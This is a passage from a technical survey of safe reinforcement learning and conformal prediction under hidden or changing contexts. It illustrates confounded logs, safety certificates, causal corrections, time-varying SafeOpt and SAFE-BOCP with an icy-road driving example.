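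The tests used 64 new simulated environments, many of them unlike those in training. The table shows average costs and rewards in a navigation task with a cost limit of 10 and a driving task with a limit of 20.

| Method | Navigation: cost | Navigation: reward | Driving: cost | Driving: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
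| Robust training | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |
| No preparation for other contexts | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |

Only Han and Feng's method met both limits. When they removed the cautious start in the navigation task, the cost first exceeded the limit and then fell as the estimate of the context improved.

This kind of caution doesn't account for errors in the context estimate, because the predicted distribution describes only how costs vary within the estimated context. If the network mistakes ice for a dry road, it predicts zero probability of a crash when driving fast. Even the worst tenth of predicted outcomes then contains no crash, and $\Delta_c$ is zero at every $\eta$. To protect the driver, the policy would also have to consider the cost on ice while ice remains possible.

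### The first steps

Inferring the context can't protect a learner until there is evidence to infer it from. The adaptive shield runs without its conformal margin for the first 100 steps of every 1,000-step episode, because it is still collecting the errors needed to calculate the margin. The estimate of the context is also weakest during those steps. Some delay is unavoidable if the margin uses only errors from the current episode, since the standard formula needs at least 49 errors to set a margin that covers 98% of errors. Using errors from earlier episodes would remove the delay, but the margin would then reflect an average over contexts and could be too small on ice.

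A long-run guarantee can hold despite this problem. Suppose a trip has 1,000 stretches, the car survives every crash, and the driver goes fast until the first crash and slowly afterward. On ice, the first crash comes after 2.5 fast stretches on average. The driver has one crash in 1,000 stretches, a rate of 0.1%, compared with about 400 crashes for someone who always drives fast. This rate meets a 5% limit even when the limit applies to ice separately, yet practically every icy trip includes a crash. The adaptive shield's theorem limits the same kind of rate, averaged over infinitely many steps, so the first 100 steps don't affect it.

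Starting with a safe policy closes this gap if the learner becomes less cautious because of what it has observed, not merely because time has passed. Han and Feng's schedule depends on the number of transitions and assumes they are as informative as those in simulation. That assumption may not hold for gentle driving.

In the braking example, the inferred weights can be wrong if the driver has never pressed the pedal beyond 0.2. The second basis function has then been zero at every step, so any value of its weight fits the data equally well. A common way to settle such ties is to choose the smallest weights, which here are 10 and 0, the weights for a dry road. The conformal margin does not reflect this uncertainty, because all the predictions so far have been accurate. At 20 metres per second, the model predicts that the car can stop within 20 metres, but on ice it needs 100. A driver who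 brakes on ice 20 metres before an obstacle hits it at nearly 18 metres per second.

A shield could prevent this by assuming the worst plausible value for any weight that the data do not determine. The driver would then have to allow 100 metres for stopping until the second weight is known. The driver can learn it safely by braking hard at low speed on a clear stretch, since a car travelling at 5 metres per second can stop within about 6 metres even on ice. The agent on the grid has no safer test of this kind, because it can find an obstacle only by stepping on it.

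## Learning from records made by someone who could see the context

A learner can avoid dangerous tests by studying records of other people's decisions, such as logs of human driving or patients' treatment histories. But those people often saw things that the records leave out. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes how the earlier decision-maker may have acted on a variable that is missing from the data, while the new policy has to choose without it. If that variable also affected the outcomes, the records are *confounded*, meaning that they mix up the effect of an action with the reasons for choosing it.

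### A careful driver's records

Suppose a driver can see whether the road is icy. They drive fast on 90% of dry trips and 10% of icy ones, and slowly on the rest. The log records speed and crashes, but not ice.

| Share of all trips | Dry | Icy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Fast trips | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| Fast trips that end in a crash | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The logged crash rate for fast driving is $0.4/82$, or 0.49%. A learner that can't see the ice and always drives fast would crash on $0.1\times0.4$, or 4%, of trips, about eight times as often. The rates differ because only one in 82 of the logged fast trips was on ice, while one in ten of the learner's trips would be. A more careful driver would leave a more misleading log. If the driver had never gone fast on ice, the log would show no crashes.

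More data doesn't help, because the log shows only what happened at the speed the driver chose. It doesn't show how the slow trips, 18% of the total, would have ended at high speed. The crash rate of always driving fast could be anywhere from 0.4%, if all of those trips would have been safe, to 18.4%, if all would have ended in a crash. Even an infinitely long log would fit both extremes, and extra trips only make a naive learner more certain of its estimate of 0.49%.

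The error can build up in longer tasks. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) constructs two problems with opposite odds for the hidden variable. The recorded decision-makers' behavior exactly cancels this difference, so the records are identical. Yet the same new policy earns $2\varepsilon H$ more over $H$ steps in one problem than in the other, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the hidden odds are from even.

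### Logged and deployed statistics

Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, give the general formulas. Let $s$ be the state that the learner observes, $w$ the hidden variable, $T(s'\mid s,a,w)$ the probability of the next state, and $\pi_b(a\mid s,w)$ the recorded person's policy. The records then show

$$P_{\text{log}}(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\sum_w p(w\mid s)\,\pi_b(a\mid s,w)\,T(s'\mid s,a,w)}{\sum_w p(w\mid s)\,\pi_b(a\mid s,w)},$$

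while a learner that can't see $w$ will encounter

$$P_{\text{dep}}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_w p(w\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,w).$$

The first formula gives extra weight to hidden conditions under which the person often chose the action. The two formulas agree if the person's choices ignored $w$, or if $w$ has no effect on what happens next. In Jing and Nakahira's example, two hidden conditions are equally likely, and an action is always safe under the first but safe only 10% of the time under the second. The recorded person never takes the action under the second condition, so the action looks 100% safe in the records, although its real safety rate is 55%.

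The second formula still averages over the hidden variable, so a method that corrects for confounding can at best give a guarantee that holds on average across contexts, unless it also separates the contexts.

### What the independence assumption costs

Jing and Nakahira assume that, given the present observable state, the hidden variable is independent of all earlier states, actions and hidden values. The observable state then behaves like an ordinary Markov decision process. On the icy road, this would mean that whether one stretch is icy doesn't depend on whether the previous one was. The assumption excludes any context that lasts for a whole episode, such as ice that covers the road for an entire trip, unless the present state already reveals it.

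That is a serious restriction, because a brake test on one stretch then gives no information about the next. The assumption also gives the wrong risk when contexts last. Over ten fast stretches, the chance of avoiding a crash is 66% if ice varies by stretch but 90% if each trip is entirely icy or entirely dry, so here the assumption overstates the risk. After a skid that no longer shows in the present state, it understates the risk on the next fast stretch.

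Kausik and colleagues prove that a standard method of estimating a policy's value can fail badly when the hidden variable has memory, even if the person whose actions were recorded never reacted to it. In their example, the true value grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the estimate grows only logarithmically.

But they also show that a context fixed for a whole episode can make the problem easier, because an algorithm can group episodes that share a context and estimate the risk in each context, not only the average. Suppose each trip has ten stretches, the car survives every crash, and the careful driver chooses a speed separately for each stretch. On average, the driver goes fast on nine stretches of a dry trip and one stretch of an icy trip. If the algorithm labels a trip dry when more than half of its stretches were fast, and icy otherwise, it mislabels fewer than 0.2%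 of trips. In the group labeled icy, the crash rate on fast stretches is about 37%, close to the true 40%.

Kausik and colleagues' algorithm groups episodes by how the state changes. It needs long episodes, contexts that differ clearly, and records that cover the actions the new policy will take. In a simulation of sepsis patients whose diabetes status was hidden, it did much better than methods that ignored the hidden condition.

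### The safety certificate

Jing and Nakahira's *safety certificate* is a rule that decides which actions a controller may take at each step, based on the risk over the rest of the episode. It expresses the chance of staying safe as a value function, which reinforcement learning algorithms already know how to estimate. The state includes a countdown $k$ of the steps left, and the process freezes at the first violation. The only reward is 1, paid when the countdown ends in a safe state. The expected reward under a policy $\pi$ is then exactly the probability of staying safe to the end:

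$$V^\pi(s,k)=\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{no violation until the end}\mid s).$$

Let $Q^\pi(s,k,a)$ be the same probability if the controller first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The certificate allows $a$ if

$$Q^\pi(s,k,a)\ \ge\ \sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s,k)\,Q^\pi(s,k,a')=V^\pi(s,k).$$

An action thus has to be at least as safe as the average action of the reference policy $\pi$. At least one action always meets this requirement, because the largest of several numbers can't be below their weighted average.

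The guarantee holds because an allowed action never lowers $V^\pi$ on average, since $Q^\pi$ is the expected value of $V^\pi$ at the next step. If $V^\pi$ starts above $1-\epsilon$, its expected value therefore stays above $1-\epsilon$ until the end of the run. At the end, $V^\pi$ is 1 if the run had no violations and 0 otherwise, so at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of runs are safe throughout.

Like a safe starting policy, the reference policy must be safe enough at the start, but only on average over the hidden variable. The rule also compares an action's risk with the reference policy's risk instead of the risk limit, so it can forbid actions that the limit would allow. Suppose the reference policy drives fast on a random half of stretches, which gives a 2% crash risk on each stretch. Driving fast has a 4% risk, so the certificate forbids it everywhere, however high the limit is.

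Confounded records can make an unsafe reference policy appear to qualify. If ice varies from one stretch of road to the next, always driving fast has a 66% chance of being safe over ten stretches. Calculated from the careful driver's log, that chance appears to be 95.2%, which just meets a 5% limit on risk.

### Recovering the true risk with a mediator

*Causal reinforcement learning* corrects value estimates for confounding. Jing and Nakahira describe a version that uses a *mediator*, a recorded variable through which the action has its entire effect.

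Suppose the log shows both the speed the driver chose and the actual speed. A driver who chooses to go fast always does. A driver who chooses to go slowly is forced by traffic to go fast on one trip in ten, equally often on ice and on dry road. Half of the trips on which the driver chose to go slowly are icy (9 out of 18), so 20% of these forced fast trips end in a crash. Weighting the two crash rates by how often the driver made each choice gives

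$$0.82\times0.49\%+0.18\times20\%=4\%,$$

which is the true rate. In general, for a mediator $m$,

$$P_{\text{dep}}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_m P_{\text{log}}(m\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}P_{\text{log}}(a'\mid s)\,P_{\text{log}}(s'\mid s,a',m).$$

This is the *front-door formula*, and every term on the right can be estimated from the records. The algorithm repeatedly fits a version of $Q^\pi$ that also depends on the mediator, then averages over the mediator to get the value used in the certificate. The correction fails if ice affects how often traffic forces the driver to speed up, or if the driver's choice affects crashes other than through actual speed.

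Jing and Nakahira tested the certificate on a simulated car with a speed limit that varied along the road. Hidden slipperiness weakened the car's acceleration and braking, and the recorded driver braked harder on slippery stretches. The target was at least an 80% chance of staying safe over ten steps. Each controller chose the strongest acceleration its rule allowed. In 100 simulations of 100 runs each, the certificate met the target, but a discrete-time control barrier function, an established safety rule, did not when calculated from the biased records.

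However, the researchers gave the certificate an unbiased $Q^\pi$ instead of estimating it from the records. The simulation therefore tests the decision rule but not the causal correction. It also can't show which rule is better when both have the same information.

### Proxies and instruments

When no mediator is available, a learner may be able to use *proxies*, which are imperfect measurements of the hidden variable, but it needs two of them. Suppose the log contains a forecast and the reading of a roadside thermometer that the driver can't see. The forecast predicts frost for 80% of icy trips and 10% of dry ones. The thermometer reads below zero on 90% of icy trips and 20% of dry ones.

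| Trips | Thermometer below zero | Crash rate when driving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, no frost forecast | 20.2% | 0.11% |
| Fast, frost forecast | 26.3% | 3.60% |
| All trips | 27.0% | Unknown |

The first two rows define a straight line, on which the crash rate rises by 0.57 points for each one-point increase in the share of below-zero readings. Extending the line to 27% gives the correct crash rate of 4%. The learner doesn't need to know how accurate either proxy is. But given the road's condition, the two proxies' errors must be unrelated, the forecast must affect crashes only through the driver's choice of speed, and the driver must not react to the thermometer. If the thermometer had nothing to do with ice, the share of below-zero readings would be the same in both groups, and the learner could not use them to extend a line.

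Sometimes the records already contain suitable proxies. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses past and current observations of the state as proxies. Adding more proxies can make an estimate more precise, but *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) warns that it also raises the risk that some of them fail to meet the conditions for a valid proxy.

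An *instrument* is a variable that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. If a dispatcher labels trips as urgent at random, and the driver goes fast on every urgent trip, the crash rate on those trips is 4%. If the driver sometimes ignores the label, the data directly show only the risk on trips where the label changed the driver's speed. Estimating the risk on other trips requires further assumptions.

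### Bounds that assume a maximum strength

Without any of these variables, a learner can still bound the risk by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the recorded choices. The *marginal sensitivity model* states the limit as

$$\frac1\Gamma\ \le\ \frac{e(a,s)}{1-e(a,s)}\cdot\frac{1-e(a,s,w)}{e(a,s,w)}\ \le\ \Gamma,$$

where $e(a,s)$ is how often the recorded person chose action $a$ in state $s$ overall, and $e(a,s,w)$ is how often they chose it under hidden condition $w$. At $\Gamma=1$ there is no confounding.

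*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the tightest bounds this assumption allows. For the careful driver's log, the upper bound on the crash rate is $0.49\%\times(0.82+0.18\,\Gamma)$, as long as $\Gamma$ is below about 200.

| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Highest possible crash rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49% |
| 2 | 0.58% |
| 10 | 1.28% |
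| 41 | 4.00% |

The bound reaches the true rate only at $\Gamma=41$. The odds that the driver goes fast are 82 to 18 overall and 1 to 9 on ice, a ratio of 41. An engineer who considers $\Gamma=10$ generous would conclude that the crash rate is between 0.41% and 1.28%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an estimate as trustworthy when this range is narrow. Here the range is narrow but excludes the true rate, because $\Gamma$ is too small.

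The records alone don't determine $\Gamma$. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) suggests calibrating it with an instrument by choosing the smallest value at which the sensitivity bound is no more optimistic than the bound from the instrument.

Hess and colleagues used synthetic data to measure how much policies improved on random choice. With weak confounding ($\Gamma=2$), a standard method that ignored the confounding did slightly better than theirs, 1.31 against 1.12. With stronger confounding ($\Gamma=8$), their method improved on random choice by 0.66 and the standard ones by only 0.07. Their method was given the correct $\Gamma$ in these tests, but it also beat a standard method over a wide range of wrong values.

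Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume no limit on the strength of the confounding. Their algorithm learns from the recorded result when the person took the action being evaluated, and otherwise assumes the worst possible reward and next state. On the icy road, this gives the upper bound of 18.4% on the chance of a crash on one fast stretch. The effect of these worst-case assumptions accumulates. Over ten fast stretches, with ice varying by stretch, the bound guarantees only a 13% chance of avoiding a crash, when the true chance is 66%.

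They tested the algorithm on 12 Atari games, hiding parts of the screen that the recorded player could see. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the recorded player scores 1, it averaged 1.04, against 0.10 for an ordinary algorithm trained on the same kind of records. The proof doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step, and an opponent's hidden position carries over from one frame to the next. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses a similar worst-case calculation on confounded records to guide a learner that then practices for itself.

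### Safety compared with a baseline

Some safety limits are relative, requiring a new policy to be at least as safe as current practice. If current practice is the recorded driver, the crash rate in the log, 0.4% of all trips, is an unbiased estimate of the driver's risk. But a learner that can't see the ice can match that rate only by driving fast on a random tenth of trips, which gives it an average reward of 4.6, compared with 8.9 for the driver.

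A learner that assists the driver can do better, because the driver's choice is evidence about the road. The road is icy on 50% of trips when the driver chooses to go slowly and on 1.2% when the driver chooses to go fast. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of evidence by tracking the recorded person's choice alongside each alternative action.

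When the baseline's results are also uncertain, Hess and colleagues estimate the largest amount by which a new policy could be worse than the baseline on average. Their theorem adds an allowance for sampling error to this estimate, so a negative estimate alone does not guarantee improvement, although they describe it as doing so. With $\Gamma=10$, outcomes between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the allowance is at least 0.30 even with a million records, which is too large for the guarantee to apply in most uses.

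A policy can also improve the average while harming many individuals. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients and two treatment decisions each. Always choosing surgery gives the best total outcome, 30, but medication would have been better in half of the cases. Choosing surgery only for the first decision gives 29 and halves the harm.

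The share of people harmed is hard to measure because nobody receives both treatments at once. Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one 50%. The share whom only the old treatment would have cured could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, and even a perfect randomized trial can't narrow that range. Li, Wu and Shi therefore assume a correlation $\rho$ between each person's two possible outcomes. If the new treatment improves the outcome by 1 unit on average and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, their formula gives a harm rate of 36% for $\rho=0$ and 13% for $\rho=0.9$. The data can't determine $\rho$, so they recommend trying a range of values. They also assume that there are no hidden confounders, so their method doesn't apply to records like the careful driver's.

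*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) aims to keep the harm rate below a chosen limit $\alpha$. It points out that treating a random share $\alpha$ of people would trivially achieve this but lose most of the benefit. The paper's guarantee holds on average across contexts, not within each context.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) applies a relative limit to a version of SafeOpt that permits a chosen rate of violations. After each trial of a new treatment, conformal prediction sets an upper bound on how well the patient would have done under standard care. The trial counts as safe if the patient's actual outcome is at most a tolerance $\omega$ below that bound.

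The bound itself can be wrong, with probability $\epsilon$, so the algorithm must aim for a stricter violation rate $\alpha'$ that satisfies

$$\alpha'+\epsilon(1-\alpha')\le\alpha .$$

For a limit of 5% and $\epsilon=1\%$, this gives a target of 4.04%. The formula treats the two kinds of error as independent. Without that assumption, the target should be 4%.

In tests on a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, the algorithm kept violations below the limit, and most of the trials it counted as violations were safe. When the conformal margin was wide or the tolerance small, it often returned to standard care.

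If the data come from a different policy, Avery and colleagues reweight them by how likely each policy was to choose each treatment. These weights can't correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment. Suppose doctors gave the standard treatment mainly to their sickest patients, and the records don't show how sick they were. The standard treatment then looks worse than it is, and the algorithm may accept a new treatment that harms patients.

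## Contexts that change, and guarantees that assume little about them

Every method so far relies on past evidence, such as test runs, recent movements or logs. If the context changes, that evidence may no longer apply. SafeOpt, which tries only settings that its statistical model certifies as safe, never removes a setting from its safe set. A speed it certified on a dry road therefore stays certified after the road freezes.

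Even settings known to be safe at the start can become unsafe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the safe settings form a disc that moves away and back every 50 steps. The single starting setting is inside the disc at step 0 but outside it at steps 30 and 170, yet SafeOpt treats it as safe throughout.

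### Leaving a margin for change

If the context changes slowly, a learner can leave a margin for the most that could change before its next decision. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove that this can prevent every violation. In their setting, action $x$ is safe in round $t$ if $g_t(x)\le0$, and $g_t$ changes by at most $D$ per round. After each round the learner sees the whole function, and then chooses an action with $g_{t-1}(x_t)+D\le0$. It follows that

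$$g_t(x_t)\ \le\ g_{t-1}(x_t)+D\ \le\ 0 .$$

The learner also needs a safe first action, and in every round some action must be safe by a fixed margin. If the losses barely change, the bound on the average shortfall from the best safe action is of order $\sqrt D$, so a fourfold increase in the speed of change doubles the bound.

A frozen bridge breaks this assumption. Suppose driving onto it removes 16 units of spare grip at once. The margin is far too small if $D$ is half a unit, but raising $D$ to 16 units restricts the driver to speeds that would be safe on the bridge, even on a dry road. Hamoud and colleagues acknowledge that a large, abrupt change can make safety impossible to guarantee.

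### Safe time-varying optimization

A driver usually learns about only one speed at a time. Li and colleagues' algorithm, TVSafeOpt, extends SafeOpt to this case with a kernel over space and time. The kernel calculates the similarity between two measurements by multiplying the similarity of their settings by a factor that shrinks as the time between them grows. In the disc example, this factor is 0.61 for constraint measurements taken 15 steps apart and 0.01 for those 45 steps apart. Old measurements therefore lose influence, and the model becomes less certain about settings the algorithm has not tried recently.

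TVSafeOpt also needs a limit $D$ on how much the constraint can change per step. At each step, it widens the previous bounds on the constraint by $D$ in both directions, then narrows them again where the model's current predictions allow. With $\ell_t(a)$ as the resulting lower bound for setting $a$, and $L$ as the limit on how fast the constraint changes with the distance $d$ between settings, the new safe set is

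$$S_t=\bigcup_{a\in S_{t-1}}\{a' : \ell_t(a)-L\,d(a,a')-D\ge0\}.$$

Suppose a car has at least 3 units of spare grip at 60 km/h, and that spare grip falls by at most one unit per extra km/h and changes by at most half a unit from one stretch of road to the next. Speeds up to 62.5 km/h are then safe on the next stretch. Without a useful new measurement, the lower bound on spare grip keeps falling by half a unit per stretch, so the top speed known to be safe falls to 62 km/h, then 61.5. After six stretches, the old measurement no longer guarantees that even 60 km/h is safe, and the driver has to slow down or measure again.

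If the two limits are correct and the constraint is smooth in both space and time, then with high probability every setting in TVSafeOpt's safe set is safe at every step. The starting settings need to be safe only at the start, a weaker requirement than Baumann and Schön place on their safe starting policy. But the safe set can become empty, and the algorithm then stops. That may be acceptable for a machine that operators can switch off, but a moving car still needs a safe action. TVSafeOpt is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal setting only once the problem stops changing.

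Li and colleagues tested TVSafeOpt on a simulated station of three gas compressors with changing demand. Its safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region. Its total shortfall from the best possible reward was also 74.9% larger than SafeOpt's. In the disc example, where the reward changed slowly, its shortfall was 77.3% smaller.

If the theorem's assumptions had held for the compressors, TVSafeOpt's safe sets would probably have contained no unsafe settings. The paper's experimental details include a version of TVSafeOpt without either limit, because the limits are hard to estimate. Using that version may explain the remaining unsafe settings.

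### Detecting a change and starting again

A learner can instead treat the context as constant until a measurement suggests otherwise. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) adds a test for changes in context to SafeOpt. If a measurement differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold, the algorithm discards its old data, returns to a backup controller and begins a new search. The method doesn't require a limit on the size of a change, but it assumes that some time passes between changes.

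The safety proof makes three further assumptions:

- the backup controller is safe in every context;
- the alarm detects every change that matters;
- the settings in use when the context changes don't cause a failure in the new one.

The last assumption is necessary because the alarm reacts only to a measurement made after the change. On the icy road, a driver who is going fast when the ice begins has a 40% chance of crashing on the first icy stretch, even if the alarm goes off at the end of that stretch. If the alarm takes three stretches to go off, the chance of a crash is $1-0.6^3$, or about 78%.

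The alarm is least sensitive while the algorithm is exploring, because SafeOpt deliberately tries settings whose outcomes are uncertain, and the threshold is higher for those settings. The theoretical threshold also rises with time, so Holzapfel and colleagues lowered it in practice to avoid missing changes. The lower threshold makes the alarm faster but increases the risk of false alarms.

The method was tested on a small quadcopter, with the gains of one of its internal controllers changed partway through. In simulation, a version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring crashed in all 50 runs. The version with the alarm never crashed, but neither did ordinary SafeOpt when limited to 15 rounds of exploration. The crashes in this test therefore came from continuing to explore an outdated safe set.

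On the real quadcopter, the two versions of SafeOpt without an alarm each crashed in 2 of 10 runs, and the version with the alarm crashed in none of its 10. This is weak evidence that the alarm helps, because if all three methods were equally safe, all four crashes would fall among the 20 runs without an alarm about 18% of the time.

### Constraints that follow a forecast

An alarm reacts to changes, while a forecast can prepare the learner for them. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, published in May, presents LILAC+, a safety layer that estimates the current context, predicts the next ones and adjusts three kinds of constraint:

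- *Context-based constraints* set limits that suit the present and predicted context. For example, a car must keep a larger gap if the forecast is for dense traffic.
- *Adaptation-speed constraints* compare how fast the context will change with how fast the agent can adapt. The agent's speed comes from the largest recent change after which it returned to permitted actions without using its fallback. If the context is likely to change faster than that, the limits tighten.
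- *Soft-to-hard constraints* turn a budget for the whole run into a limit on each step. With 5 units left for 100 steps, the basic limit is 0.05 per step, and a risky forecast lowers it.

The agent may take an action only if it satisfies all three. Otherwise, the safety layer substitutes a permitted action or a fallback.

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ in a simulator where a car merges onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change. The table shows averages over 30 runs. Violations count the time steps with a safety violation, and clearance measures the distance kept from danger.

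| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

Fixed constraints alone removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two-thirds of the rest but got 8% less reward than the fixed constraints. It had fewer violations even though it kept less clearance, which suggests that it did more than keep a larger distance everywhere. But the comparison doesn't include stricter fixed constraints or established safe learning algorithms, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from adapting.

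The experiment also doesn't address hidden contexts, because the detector reads the traffic and noise conditions directly from the simulator. Tomashevskiy states that the safety arguments hold only if the context is detected and predicted accurately enough. They also assume that the constraints correctly describe what is safe and that a permitted action or fallback exists. Under those assumptions, the safety result follows almost immediately, because the agent takes only actions that satisfy the constraints.

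### A guarantee for any sequence of contexts

SAFE-BOCP, Zhang and colleagues' version of SafeOpt, needs no limit on change, alarm or forecast. In return, it permits a violation rate $\alpha$ above zero. It keeps a running count of excess violations,

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha'),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if trial $t$ was unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\alpha'$ is an internal target slightly below $\alpha$. This counter determines the multiplier $\beta$ that SafeOpt applies to its standard deviations. The multiplier is 0 when the counter is at or below 0, about 2 when it is 0.95, and infinite when it is 1 or more. With an infinite multiplier, the algorithm is *locked*, meaning that it can choose only from its starting set of safe settings.

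A slightly rearranged version of Zhang and colleagues' proof shows why this works. Let $t^\ast$ be the last trial at which the algorithm was not locked, and let $V$ be the number of violations before it. The counter was below 1 at that point, so adding up its changes gives

$$\Delta_1+\eta\,\big(V-\alpha'(t^\ast-1)\big)<1 .$$

Trial $t^\ast$ can add one more violation, and later trials add none because they all use the starting set. Over $T$ trials, the total is therefore at most

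$$\alpha'(T-1)+\frac{1-\Delta_1}{\eta}+1 ,$$

and the algorithm chooses $\alpha'$ so that this equals $\alpha T$. With 1,000 trials, a limit of 5%, $\eta=2$ and a counter that starts at 0, $\alpha'$ is 4.85%. The proof works only if $\alpha'$ is not negative, which takes at least 30 trials with these settings.

The argument uses no probabilities and no assumption about how the constraint behaves. Zhang and colleagues state it for a fixed constraint, but it holds for any sequence of contexts if the starting set is safe in all of them and the learner finds out whether each trial was unsafe. The moving disc violates the first condition because its only starting setting becomes unsafe.

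If measurements are noisy, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless its result clears the safety threshold by a margin. For 25 trials, 90% confidence and Gaussian noise, this margin is about 2.6 standard deviations. The published proof omits the case where noise makes even a trial from the starting set count as unsafe. The guarantee still holds, because such false errors only keep the algorithm locked for longer.

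In simulations with a violation limit of 10%, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the limit whether or not the statistical model was correct. With a correct model and a large enough norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best possible value, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP, so permitting violations improved the result only slightly when SafeOpt's assumptions held. With a wrong model, SafeOpt's violation rate exceeded 10%. On film ratings, where a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5, SafeOpt also missed its target of zero violations, while SAFE-BOCP met each limit tested.

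### Violations that cluster in time

The counter has no lower limit, so a long safe period builds up an allowance for later violations. In the example with 1,000 trials, suppose the first 900 are on dry roads and all are safe. The counter falls to about −87. The road then freezes, and each unsafe trial adds about 1.9. The algorithm can make 47 unsafe choices in a row before it locks. If each is a fast stretch on ice and the car survives every crash, it will crash about 19 times. The guarantee still holds, since 47 is less than 5% of 1,000.

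The multiplier is also 0 for most of this period, so the algorithm accepts any setting that is safe by its model's best guess, without a margin. The model may learn from the first few unsafe trials that conditions have changed, but the guarantee doesn't require it to.

Online conformal prediction has a similar weakness, because its margin takes time to adjust after a change. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size grows with the square root of the speed of change. Their long-run guarantee depends only on the record of hits and misses, so engineers can improve the predictions without losing the guarantee. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) improves the predictions to respond faster to changes. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also gives bounds for shorter periods,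 without knowing the size of the shift in advance.

A drawback of keeping the long-run miss rate very close to its target is that the method must correct for chance. With a 5% target and 1,000 independent predictions, a method whose miss probability is exactly 5% on every prediction makes 50 misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A method that must always finish within 2 of 50 therefore has to widen or narrow its margin even when nothing about the road has changed.

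Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculate this cost. They require the miss rate after $T$ predictions to be within $\kappa T^{-\beta}$ of its target for every possible sequence, where $\beta$ is now an exponent between 0 and 1. If the data are in fact independent, the smallest achievable total error in the chance of covering each outcome is of order

$$T^{\max\{1/2,\ \beta\}} .$$

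Up to $\beta=1/2$, the requirement doesn't change this rate, because learning from limited data already produces a total error of order $\sqrt T$. At $\beta=1$, the level that the constant-step rule guarantees, the average error per prediction never shrinks to zero under any algorithm. A safety limit, however, only has to prevent too many violations, not too few. Gui and colleagues show that the looser of the two sides determines the rate, so a learner that is allowed to stay below its limit can avoid the extra error.

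### Average and conditional coverage

Violations can also cluster in one kind of case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. With 95% *average coverage*, the range contains the true result for 95% of patients, but it could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they make up no more than 5% of patients. *Conditional coverage* requires 95% coverage for every combination of age, symptoms and other recorded features.

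No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution of the data when the features vary continuously. A new patient's exact combination of features has almost certainly not occurred before. Without assuming smoothness, the method can't rule out that patients with exactly those features respond quite differently from patients with similar ones. To allow for this, it must give ranges of infinite expected length. This result doesn't apply to feature values that recur, such as a recorded road condition of "icy". *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that researchers have proved similar results for predicting a conditional mean or median.

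A weaker goal is to keep the error rate at or below $\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $p$ of cases. An average error rate of $\alpha p$ is enough, as the calculation for rare contexts in the first section implies. For example, an average of 0.5% ensures a rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that works for all distributions and all such groups can do much better. The lower average requires a wider margin, and split conformal prediction needs at least 199 recorded errors to set a 99.5% margin, compared with 19 for a 95% one.

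This reduction works even if nobody can observe the group. In the icy road example, if ice occurs on at least 10% of trips, an average crash rate of 0.5% guarantees a crash rate of at most 5% on ice. The majority rule for three brake tests meets the 0.5% limit, with an average crash rate of 0.42%.

### Protecting groups that the learner can observe

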